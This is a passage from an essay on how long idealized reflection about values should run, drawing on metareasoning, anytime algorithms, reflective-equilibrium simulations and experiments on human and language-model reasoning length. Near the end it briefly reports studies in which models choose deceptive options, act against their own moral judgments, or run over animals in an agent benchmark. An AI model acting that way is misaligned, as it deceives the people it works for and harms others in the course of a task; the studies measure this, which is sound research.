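Carlsmith raises the possibility that two people could read every book and have every relevant experience, yet reach different conclusions because they did so in a different order. Suppose one woman reads an egoist novel first, and then finds a memoir about a life spent helping strangers sentimental. Her twin reads the memoir first and finds the novel cold. Both go on to read everything else without ever changing their minds again, so each woman's reflection converges, but on a different view.

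A simple model shows how reflection can settle firmly on an accidental answer. A woman begins with one selfish reason and one generous reason in memory. Each time she faces a choice, she picks one of her remembered reasons at random, acts on it, and adds another copy of it to her memory. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. With probability 1, the share of selfish reasons in her memory settles toward a fixed value. After 10,000 choices, that final value will very probably be within one percentage point of the current share. At the start, though, every final share from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Of a thousand women who start in the same state, about half will end up mostly selfish.

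This model shows that an answer may be stable because of habit. It isn't a realistic model of moral thought, since nobody in it ever criticizes a reason. Observing one person for longer won't reveal whether habit is the cause. One would have to run her reflection several times, with a different order of experiences each time, and compare the results.

Specifying a fully informed self directly, without describing how it came to know everything, avoids the question of what order it learned things in. Carlsmith doubts that this narrows the set of possible idealized selves enough. If facts about the world don't settle what a person should want for its own sake when she knows a few of them, they don't settle it when she knows them all. Two people could agree on every fact about grief and still give different weights to suffering and attachment. Full information shows each of them exactly what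 she would give up by favoring one over the other, but she still has to decide whether to do so.

### Hoping for convergence

Carlsmith suggests that the limit view could answer most of these difficulties if the differences disappear in the end, as they might. The order in which people read books may make little difference once they avoid obvious mistakes. Very different procedures, and very different versions of galaxy Joe, might arrive at roughly the same basic values. He presents this as a hope, and it resembles the one Peirce attributed to scientists. But the scientists could watch their measurements of light converge, whereas nobody has observed a fully informed person, let alone compared two. Simulations of much simpler reasoners might offer some clues.

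Partial agreement among a person's possible ideal selves would still be worth having. Carlsmith thinks few of his would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium. If nearly all of them would reject these aims, he would be wrong to adopt them, even if those selves disagree about much else. He also thinks a person in his position might reasonably prefer the world any of these selves would create to the one he would create without further reflection.

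Firth's formula already requires something like unanimity, because it refers to how *any* ideal observer would react. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, inferred that if ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory lies somewhere between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Ben-Moshe thinks Smith's view allows a similar position. Manners that people admire in Russia may seem rude at the French court, and better information need not remove the difference. But a slaveholding society can approve of slavery only by disregarding enslaved people, which a spectator who considers everyone affected can't do.

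Some people might argue that the chance of different reflection procedures converging is reason enough to defer to idealized reflection. A person who ignores the procedures misses something if they converge, while a person who defers to them loses nothing if they don't, since no outcome is then better than another. One of Carlsmith's readers rejected this wager for people who already have firm convictions. A woman committed to preventing suffering might give up that commitment because of a procedure's fairly arbitrary result, which would be a real loss by her present values. The wager works better for someone whose values are still largely unformed.

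Even if every reflection procedure converged on the same result, people might not be obliged to follow it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self could turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. A committed defender of the limit view would say that the friend would then be choosing what is bad for him, but this follows only if the limit defines his good. The friend could deny that it does while accepting that every procedure leads to Voldemort.

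## Stopping when more thought is no longer worth its cost

The limit view doesn't specify when to act. A woman whose doctor needs an answer by Friday can't wait for a verdict she would never revise, and neither can an AI with deadlines. On another view, she should always have a usable answer and keep thinking only while she expects the improvement to be worth more than the time it takes. How long she reflects would depend on the question and on what else she could do with the time, so nobody would have to choose a number of years in advance.

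### Answers that are ready at any time

Computer scientists developed this approach for machines that have to act on time. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, used the example of a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but objects arrive irregularly, so it might have ten seconds for one object and then have to deal with three at once. A program that returns nothing until eight seconds have passed is useless to a robot that has six. Dean and Boddy recommended what they called anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way over time.

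A performance profile is a curve showing how good a program's answer is after each amount of thinking time. Dean and Boddy described several shapes. A program with a one-shot profile gives nothing useful until a certain time and its full benefit from then on. With a linear profile, every extra second adds the same amount, and with diminishing returns, each extra second adds no more than the one before. If returns diminish and several objects share a deadline, the robot should always work on the object whose answer is currently improving fastest. When the deadlines differ, Dean and Boddy's method also accounts for which objects will still be on the belt at each moment.

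These profiles all assume that an answer never gets worse with more thought. Dean and Boddy acknowledged exceptions, such as when the world changes while the robot is thinking and its observations go out of date. Reflection may provide others. Suppose the correct verdict on the grief-removing drug is the one the woman would finally settle on. In the original example, her reflection has a one-shot profile, because her verdict is wrong up to step 109 and right from step 110. In the version with a third, very slow argument, her verdict is right until about step 140, wrong until about step 690, and right again after that, which fits none of the profiles. An anytime process only has to be expected to improve, so reflection could still be one if there are a few cases like this, but not if there are many.

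It also matters whether a person knows her deadline. If she knows she has fifty years, she can spend thirty of them questioning everything she believes and the last twenty putting her views back together. If someone unexpectedly stops her in year thirty, her answer may be worse than the one she started with. Computer scientists call a program that needs to know its running time in advance a contract algorithm. One can turn it into an interruptible, or anytime, algorithm by running it for one year, then starting afresh with two years, then four, and so on, keeping the answer from the longest completed run. After the first run, the longest completed run always accounts for at least a quarter of the total time so far. This method repeats some work, and it can be applied to a person's reflection only if she can start afresh each time, as a simulated person could.

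Most real systems combine several such programs, and a controller has to divide the time among them. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed ways to do this in areas such as real-time diagnosis and robot control, where finding the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. A person reflecting on the drug also has to divide her time between learning more about its effects and thinking about what grief is worth to her.

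### The price of another year

Russell and Wefald developed a general account of when to keep thinking in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They define the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the choice of action, minus what is lost by the delay.

Suppose a man rates one job offer at 10 and another at 8. Another day's thought has a 20% chance of raising his rating of the second job to 13 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 6.75. It improves his choice only in the first case, by 3 points, so the expected gain is 0.6. If the extra day loses him 0.5 points, it is worth taking. But if it could raise the second job to at most 9.9, he would choose the first job whatever he learned, and he would gain nothing from the extra thought. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, gives both reasons for not computing: the time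 lost may outweigh the gain, or the computation may be unable to make a difference.

The chapter assumes that the reasoner knows what each action will lead to but not how good the result will be. This fits reflection on values well. The woman, for example, knows what the drug does but is still trying to work out how much its effects matter.

The same comparison can set a length for a whole period of reflection. Suppose t years of thought are worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) in total, and each year costs 1. The value of more thought then starts at 10 points a year and gradually shrinks, following 10e^(−t/10). It falls to the cost of 1 when

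t = 10 ln 10,

or about 23 years. By then the answer is worth 90 and the thinking has cost 23, which leaves 67. Stopping several years too early or too late does little harm, since the net value is still about 63 at 15 years and 62 at 35.

If a year of thought subtracts only 0.1 points, the best stopping point moves to about 46 years. Each further tenfold cut in this penalty adds another 23 years, so even at a millionth of a point per year, she should stop after about 161 years. This low sensitivity to the penalty depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that t years of thought are worth 100t/(t + 10), which also approaches 100 but more slowly.

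| Cost of a year | Stop if thought is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) | Stop if thought is worth 100t/(t + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 years | 22 years |
| 0.1 | 46 years | 90 years |
| 0.000001 | 161 years | about 31,600 years |
| 0 | never | never |

It hardly matters which curve is right when the cost is 1, but at a cost of one millionth, one curve gives a reflection period nearly 200 times as long as the other. As the cost falls, the stopping point depends more on small gains far into the reflection, which people know least about.

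The last row matters most for proposals like Christiano's. Nobody has to carry out the run that defines his AI's goal, so another million years of hypothetical thought takes no actual time or compute. As long as further thought has any expected benefit, the rule never ends the run, and the view becomes the limit view. The AI can sensibly stop estimating the result when a better estimate isn't worth the extra time and compute, but that leaves b unspecified.

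A designer could set an arbitrary penalty for each hypothetical year of reflection. In the example, a penalty of 1 per year gives a budget of 23 years and a penalty of 0.1 gives 46, so choosing the penalty amounts to choosing the budget. The only advantage over setting the budget directly is that the length would adjust to the question. For a question on which thought yields its benefits ten times faster, a penalty of 1 would end reflection after about 4.6 years.

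A better defense is that long reflection can have costs even when the years are free. Take the earlier supposition that each year brings a 0.1% chance of lasting corruption, and suppose that a corrupted answer is worthless. The expected value of the answer is then about

100(1 − e^(−t/10)) × e^(−0.001t),

which is highest at about 46 years. After that, the growing risk of corruption outweighs the benefit of further thought. This gives a hypothetical run an end without any invented price, but someone has to know how fast the risk accumulates and be able to say which changes count as corruption.

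### When the answer stops moving

A person who can't estimate the gain from further thought might stop when her answer holds steady. This works badly in the opening drug example. If the woman stops as soon as one more step changes her support by less than 0.001, she stops at step 21, where her support peaks at about +0.59. She then takes the drug, long before the slow argument could change her mind.

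Her opinion is steady at step 21 because the quick argument still adds support about as fast as the slow one removes it. Her support also peaks then, so she feels surest when she is furthest from her final view.

Estimating the value of each step separately would be even worse. Once she favors the drug, no single step before the 110th changes her verdict, so each one seems worthless and she would stop after the first. She can see the steps' combined value only by considering a long stretch of thought as a whole.

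A test with a longer window works better here. If she stops only when her support has stayed within a range of 0.1 for the last 50 steps, she continues until about step 228, well after she has turned against the drug. But a longer window helps only with arguments that take effect within it. In the version with a third, very slow argument, the same test stops her at about step 192, when she is against the drug, and she never reaches the final reversal near step 690.

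Hansen and Zilberstein took a more careful approach in *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996). Their method for deciding when to stop accounts for variation in a program's progress, the time spent checking that progress, and how accurately the current answer can be assessed. The last is the weak point for the woman, because she has only her own sense of how good her answer is.

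She might do better to consult a record of similar decisions. Suppose it shows that 30% of people who seemed settled at step 20 had changed their minds by step 200, and were right to do so. Suppose also that taking the drug by mistake would lose her 100 points and each step of thought uses up 0.1. Another 180 steps would then use up 18 points and save her 30 on average, so she should continue even if she feels settled. The stopping rule is most useful when applied this way, because it relies on evidence about how reflection tends to go instead of on how it feels to the person reflecting.

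### Beliefs that are never finished

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that learns from such records in mathematics. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what long computations will output, and revises them day by day as a slow deductive process proves new theorems. The goal is to make good guesses well before the proofs arrive.

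"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who assigns it a probability of 50% will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Suppose the reasoner keeps the price at 50 cents for claims that some distant digit of π is a 7. About one such claim in ten is true, so a trader who sells these shares makes an average of 40 cents on each. If the price never changed, the trader could risk a limited amount and earn unlimited profits as deduction settled the digits. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can exploit it this way. It must therefore eventually bring the price near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has computed.

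A logical inductor is a good model of an anytime process, because it has beliefs at every stage and always has more to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good method for refining beliefs about logic "can never be entirely finished". They also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. A person who wants to defer to her later self would want a similar reason to trust that later self.

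However, the reasoner's beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit, and the other main properties hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. If the first million days of probabilities were replaced with nonsense, the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, so a proof that a reasoner is a logical inductor gives no assurance about its beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about", which is required for a stopping rule based on the time and compute that more thought would take.

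In principle, an AI could use logical induction to estimate the number U in Christiano's proposal, since U is the output of a long computation, and it would have a usable estimate every day. But the AI can't estimate the output until the computation is defined, including when it ends. A logical inductor could estimate the results of both fifty years and a million years of reflection without having any reason to prefer one as its goal.

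### The long reflection

When living people reflect, the time it takes is a real drawback. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Discussions of the idea have mentioned periods of tens of thousands of years. The topic page *long reflection* describes a strategy with two stages, one of which takes precedence over the other.

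A variant of the earlier calculation explains why safety should come first. Suppose a civilization's reflection is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/1000)) after t years, a catastrophe destroys everything with probability r in each year it waits, and the danger ends when it finally acts. The best time to stop is then about

t = 1000 ln(1 + 1/(1000r)).

If the annual risk is one in a thousand, the civilization should stop after about 690 years. It has an even chance of surviving that long, and its answer is then worth half of the maximum, so the expected value is only 25. If it first reduces the risk to one in a million, it should reflect for about 6,900 years, and the expected value rises to about 99. These figures are invented and hold only if acting ends the danger, but they show that a long reflection makes sense only for a civilization that is already very safe.

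Delay also hurts people who are alive now. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill asks whether society should accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance as fast as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He now treats the long reflection as only one proposal for a "viatopia", his word for a state from which society can reach a close-to-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. His provisional conditions for a viatopia include keeping many different futures possible and arranging public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. The essay does not specify how long a viatopia should last.

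In an interview that Wiblin (2026) summarizes, MacAskill compares the aim to the US Constitutional Convention. He wants people to lock in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, and he warns that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. Such a constitution resembles an anytime process because a country always has usable laws and can amend them later.

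This means a society loses much less by waiting than it would if all decisions had to wait for the end of reflection. It can cure a disease today and still spend centuries deciding whether to settle other galaxies. The difficult cases are decisions that are both urgent and hard to reverse, such as how much power to hand over to AI systems. A society may have to make those decisions using whatever answer it has.

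Longer reflection could also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, a thousand years of reflection might return us to the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't a random walk in general, because many forces shape culture and beliefs. But he thought that we are probably doing better than average, and that gains such as the abolition of slavery could have failed to happen.

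A pure random walk wouldn't quite justify Patel's worry, since its expected position in a thousand years is the same as today's. Reflection would then bring no expected improvement, and any downside to waiting would be a reason to stop at once. For values to get worse on average, something has to pull them back toward a typical level. If that pull removed a tenth of our lead over that level every century, about 35% of the lead would remain after a thousand years. The case for a long reflection depends heavily on whether deliberate reflection would resist such a pull better than ordinary history does, which is an open question.

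### What counts as a gain

To apply the stopping rule, we have to measure the gain from more thought and its cost on the same scale. The robot's owner can set that scale by deciding how much a misplaced object costs the factory. A person reflecting on her values has no owner to set the scale, and the scale is part of what she is trying to work out.

In the earlier calculation with the record of similar decisions, the woman kept reflecting because she would lose 100 points if she took the drug by mistake. That figure depends on how much she values her attachments. If she cared mainly about avoiding suffering, she might put the loss at 20, since the drug would at least spare her a lot of pain. Another 180 steps would then save her only 6 points on average but use up 18, so she would stop and take the drug.

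At step 21 she has grasped most of the quick argument, about suffering, but little of the slow one, about attachment, so she is likely to choose the lower figure. A person who uses her current values to decide whether to question them will tend to stop too soon whenever they are missing something important.

She could allow for this by giving weight to both figures. With equal weights, the expected gain from another 180 steps is exactly 18, the same as the cost, so any small change in the weights determines whether she should continue. This is more reasonable than relying on one figure, but the weights are also judgments about value, and more reflection could change them.

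Another option is to count only benefits that almost anyone would want. MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies have similar goods, including scientific knowledge, material abundance and very low levels of catastrophic risk. People who disagree about the ideal future can often agree that a plan with less risk and more knowledge is better, but they will disagree when they have to trade one good for another. Someone who cares most about people now alive will count a year's delay in curing a disease as a serious loss, while someone who cares mostly about the far future may consider that loss negligible compared with the benefit of a slightly wiser decision.

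The problem is worse on the constitutive reading, because more reflection can't make the result more accurate. She can't call the result after 200 steps better than the result after 100 until something determines which one is the standard.

### Deciding how long to decide

Even with an agreed measure, deciding whether more thought is worth the time and compute itself takes thought. Someone might then wonder how long to spend on that decision, and how long to spend answering that further question.

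*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose someone has to bet on a distant digit of π. Under standard decision theory, he should act on everything that follows from what he knows, including the digit, even if computing it would cost more than he could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

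In an example adapted from Lipman, an agent can take $100 or gamble on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. The gamble pays $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is. He could choose without checking, or he could test the number on a computer. If he doesn't know which test to use, he could buy a book of algorithms, but then he has to decide whether it is worth buying. Economists often assume that such a person makes imperfect choices because thinking takes time and resources, but that he chooses the best way of thinking. Lipman noted that this seems inconsistent, since choosing a way of thinking can be just as hard.

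Lipman builds up the person's options in levels. The first level contains actions, the second adds procedures for choosing among those actions, the third adds procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He then looks for a fixed point, which is a set of options that already includes every way the person has of resolving uncertainty about those same options. Further levels add nothing to such a set. Lipman completes the model by assuming that the person picks the option they perceive as best.

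The finite levels generally aren't enough to reach a fixed point. A procedure at any level can address only uncertainty that arose at lower levels. But after all the finite levels, there is a new procedure outside them that performs one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. Lipman therefore continued the construction with transfinite numbers, which come after all the ordinary counting numbers. He proved that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point, provided that no single computation reveals too much.

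These levels are part of the economist's description of the person in the model, who doesn't have to think through them himself. Lipman thus showed that one can consistently describe someone with limited powers of thought as choosing the best procedure he can see. But he allowed that the person's perceptions might be highly imperfect or even totally inaccurate, so the woman who stops at step 21 because she expects nothing from further thought could fit his model.

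In practice, people can often ignore the regress because each level takes much less time than the one below it. If someone spends ten hours thinking, one hour planning those ten, six minutes deciding how long to plan, and so on, the total is only about 11.1 hours. Dean and Boddy did not count the time their robot spent scheduling its thinking, because their scheduling method was simple and the robot had few events to consider. Horvitz and Breese (1990) did count planning time in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, because resources used for planning how to reason are no longer available for carrying out the solution. They studied how to divide limited resources between the two.

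Reflection on values may not get easier from one level to the next in this way. To decide how long to think about grief, the woman has to judge whether slow arguments about attachment are worth considering, which is close to the question she started with. She can still use rough rules, such as sleeping on any irreversible decision, which may work well even if they aren't the best possible.

Lipman also considered a simpler way to limit the options, by capping the number of steps. He thought a cap was clearly appropriate when a person has to decide within a finite time and each computation takes at least some minimum amount of time. Where there is no obvious maximum, he found a cap "rather artificial" because "typically, there should be time for one more computation." The woman with an appointment on Friday has a natural limit, but a hypothetical person with an unlimited computer always has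 time for another step.

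## Does the length of reflection change the answer?

The arguments for a million-year run and for short runs both depend on how the answer V(b) changes as the budget b grows. This is partly an empirical question. Researchers have simulated the search for reflective equilibrium, had people judge moral dilemmas under time pressure or after a delay, and varied how long language models reason before they answer.

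Their results are easy to misread because changing, improving and settling are different. An answer changes between two budgets if V(b) differs between them. It improves if the later answer does better by a standard from outside the reflection process, such as the known solution to a puzzle. It settles if V(b) stays the same at every larger budget. A man who talks himself into a conspiracy theory and never doubts it again has changed his answer and settled on the new one, but he hasn't improved it. A woman who never moves from her first reaction has also settled, although reflection had no effect on her answer. An experiment has to end at some budget, so it can show at most that the answer stayed the same over the range it tested.

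### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the usual loose description of reflective equilibrium into a program. In the program, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with the logical relations among them given in advance. For the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by killing one, the pool might include "It is always obligatory to save the largest number of lives possible" and "It is impermissible to push the man off the bridge." The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool.

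The program scores each combination of commitments and theory. In the worked examples, the score is

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher for a theory with few principles and many implications. Faithfulness falls when she gives up commitments she started with. She first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls and the number of possible states is finite, so she always stops eventually, even without a budget.

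In one example she starts by accepting five sentences, s3 to s7, none of which implies another. Two possible principles, s1 and s2, contradict each other, and each would account for three of the five. In the first step she adopts s2 and s3 as principles, and in the second she revises her commitments to match them exactly. Although her theory and commitments now agree completely, in the third step she drops s3 as a principle because the simpler theory is worth the loss of fit. In the fourth she gives it up as a commitment too, and the fifth and sixth steps change nothing. She would therefore end up accepting s3 on a budget of two steps, but not on a budget of four or more.

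Luck matters more than the length of reflection in this example. In the first step, s1 and s7 would have scored the same as s2 and s3, and the program breaks such ties at random. If the tie goes the other way, she ends with s1 as her only principle. The two possible end states share one sentence, s5, and contradict each other on four of the other six. Both have the highest possible score, and more time would not move her from one to the other.

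Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starts, and 95% of the runs ended at the highest possible score. When they instead varied the weights in the four worked examples, 88% did. The procedure therefore seldom gets stuck at a poor score, but this isn't evidence of improvement by an independent standard, because the agent chooses every step to raise that same score. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) comes closer to such evidence by linking a version of reflective equilibrium for language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness, both in theory and in experiments. That is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, but accuracy is hard to measure when the question is what to value.

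The number of steps depends heavily on how large a step the agent can take. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* covers 576,000 setups across four variants of the model, with topics of six to nine sentences plus their negations. Agents that could compare every possible theory or set of commitments at each step often revised their commitments just once before stopping. Agents that could change their attitude to only one sentence at a time took significantly more steps, and the number grew with the size of the topic. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers interrupted runs that exceeded 100 adjustments or split into more than 400 branches at ties, which left about 0.5% of the setups without results.

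A step budget would favor an agent who compares every possible set of commitments at each step, while a computation budget would favor one who changes at most one commitment at a time. With nine sentences that she can accept, reject or leave open, the first agent has 3^9, or 19,683, sets to compare at each step, and the second has 19. The first halts after fewer steps but does far more work in each. At 25 sentences she would have to compare about 850 billion sets, so any realistic reflector has to move in small steps. But an agent who does so may reach a state that no small change improves, even though a better one lies further away. In the simulations, this happened more often as topics grew. More time wouldn't help an agent who has settled in such a state, though a larger step might.

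Later simulations with the same model compared different starting points. About 13,600 random setups led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning the highest possible score with a theory that matches the commitments exactly. In 77% of these, the agent reached the same full equilibrium however ties were broken. Among 2,444 pairs of agents who began with different commitments on the same topic and each had a single end point, only 27% reached the same one. Reflection still brought agents closer together, since 7% of the starting pairs had logically compatible commitments, compared with 31% of the pairs of end points. When the simulations tried every possible starting position on seven-sentence topics, about 870 starts on a typical topic reached full equilibrium, and they ended at only 22 different points.

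Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found a similar pattern in their own model. Every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. This lack of convergence is a bigger worry than slow reflection for proposals that extrapolate the values of all humanity, because everyone can finish reflecting and still disagree.

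All these agents settle partly because of how their designers built them. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment, suggests that a real person's conclusions might wander chaotically among several stable regions as she goes back over old arguments. Beisbart and colleagues' agent can't do this, since its score never falls. It also can't think of a new sentence, because the pool contains everything relevant from the start. Real reflection produces new considerations, which are the main reason to expect a late change of mind. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how soon a person would settle, though they are good evidence that a settled answer may depend on the starting point or on chance.

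### Seconds and minutes of human thought

Most experiments on people have tested the theory that we recoil quickly from killing one person to save several and approve of it only after slower calculation. If this is right, people should make more utilitarian judgments (accepting the sacrifice) when they have longer to think.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found some evidence that the time people spend deliberating changes their moral judgments. In one experiment they gave people either a short or a long fixed time to answer, and in another they encouraged people to answer swiftly or to deliberate thoroughly. Faster answers were less utilitarian, but only in dilemmas where using an innocent person to save the group was a severe moral violation. Even the long condition lasted minutes at most.

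*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016) reports a larger experiment in which neither time pressure nor distraction changed people's moral judgments or charitable giving. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States responded to four trolley-type dilemmas and made four decisions about giving money to charity. Some had to answer quickly and others had to wait. In a separate comparison, some did a distracting mental task. The result counts strongly against a general rule that extra time makes people more utilitarian, but the study didn't exactly repeat Suter and Hertwig's experiments, so an effect confined to a few kinds of dilemma could still exist.

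Both of those experiments compared groups, which can hide changes of mind that cancel out. In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each participant twice. Participants first answered under time pressure while holding something in memory, then answered again after thinking for as long as they wanted. Across four studies, more than 70% of those who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had already given it the first time. This figure leaves out people who ended up rejecting the sacrifice, and participants may have repeated their first answer to appear consistent.

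Extra time had a clearer effect when people had an argument to consider. In an experiment in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene described consensual incest between adults and gave participants either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when participants had extra time to deliberate. Time seems to have helped them distinguish a good argument from a bad one, which looks like improvement. But the researchers relied on their own view of which argument was stronger, and the extra time was only a matter of minutes.

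In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers, who had already spent years on such questions. They varied the order in which the philosophers saw versions of the trolley problem, and the wording of a choice between public health programs. Order and wording affected the philosophers as much as they affected other academics. Making participants wait, while encouraging them to consider variants of the case and other ways to describe it, didn't reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the issues in question.

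The order effects were no smaller among participants who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand. Someone can therefore feel that she has settled a question when the order of two examples could still change her answer. The enforced wait was brief, so its failure is weak evidence about longer reflection. The philosophers' years of training are more relevant, though we can't tell from the experiment what the same people would have thought without them. The experiment also measured their answers to a short survey, and a philosopher might correct for order over several months of writing about the problem.

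### Reasoning length in language models

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of short and long reflection than people do. A researcher can run the same model on the same question many times and let it reason longer in some runs than in others, whereas a person who has thought about a question can't return to her earlier state. Researchers measure the length of the reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

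Models don't always keep to a requested budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on school math problems with requested limits on its reasoning. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256 and 735 when the target was 1,024. Its accuracy was the same throughout. The length seems to have depended mostly on the problem, so reporting only the requested budgets would have overstated the range tested.

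In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026), an independent researcher, compared five models' moral judgments with reasoning turned on and off. In April 2026, Madur gave the models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and current policy dilemmas. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose a label for the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules).

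| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Even the larger changes in verdict are hard to separate from noise. When a model answered the same question three times, its verdicts varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Taking a majority vote removes only some of this variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, but 33 tokens is only a sentence or two, so its result is almost no evidence about long reflection. Gemini's "off" setting still involved minimal thinking. All five models changed their framework label more often than their verdict, which suggests that reasoning affected how they justified an answer more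 than which answer they gave.

On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, they agreed slightly more after reasoning. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But a dissenter also appeared on four scenarios where the models had been unanimous. Madur treats the gain as tentative because it wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Asking the models again would also probably have produced some movement in both directions even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur sorted the scenarios by whether the models disagreed without reasoning.

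Reasoning seems more likely to improve consistency across irrelevant details. Madur varied features such as a person's nationality or religion in ten scenarios and counted how many produced inconsistent verdicts. With reasoning, the count fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. These numbers are small, and a changed verdict isn't always an error, because the features also included age and criminal history, which can sometimes matter morally.

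*Think Before You Lie* (2026) varied length more finely. It told models to deliberate for exactly 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing between an honest and a deceptive option, and recorded the probability they gave to each. One dilemma asked whether to correct a manager who had credited the model with a teammate's analysis. As the paper's subtitle, *How Reasoning Leads to Honesty*, suggests, models tended to favor the honest option more after deliberating. People supplied the labels, so this is an improvement only for someone who already prefers honesty, though few would object to that preference in most of these cases.

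A fixed budget can also be long enough for one model to finish reasoning but too short for another. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes chose an action that conflicted with their own moral judgment. Thinking about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back toward that judgment more than an equally long task with no moral content did. Llama-3.1-8B made about 30% as many violating choices as it did after the other task, and OLMo-3 made about 72% as many. But with a budget of 512 tokens, Llama finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and OLMo-3 in only 8%, so the OLMo-3 result mostly describes what happens when a model is interrupted and has to decide before it finishes reasoning.

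In *Principled Under Pressure*, the subject of the reasoning made a difference that length alone didn't. *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals, similarly found that longer reasoning reduced killing only when the agent's instructions also mentioned morality. Even then, doubling the tokens often had almost no effect until the model passed some threshold, and Claude Opus 4.8 was unaffected. The verdict on the grief-removing drug also stayed the same through repeated doublings shortly before it reversed.

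We can learn even less about the effect of length by comparing models. The two models that reasoned the most finished at opposite ends of the ranking. DeepSeek V3.1 used 1,720 reasoning tokens per call and drove over 2.4% of the animals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used 1,029 and drove over 38.7%. This difference probably comes from something about the models other than how long they reasoned.

More reasoning didn't reliably remove human-like biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and measured how much reasoning they did. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself, was as strong after the longest reasoning as with none, but a small change to the prompt shifted the effect on every item. As with Paxton, Ungar and Greene's participants, the material the reasoner was given seems to have mattered more than time alone.

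### When longer reasoning did worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy. Models stayed accurate at every reasoning length on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers built tasks that might show the effect. Because these tasks have correct answers, they are a proper test of whether reasoning improves the result.

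In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The model would find the simple answer, return to the distractions and then abandon that answer.

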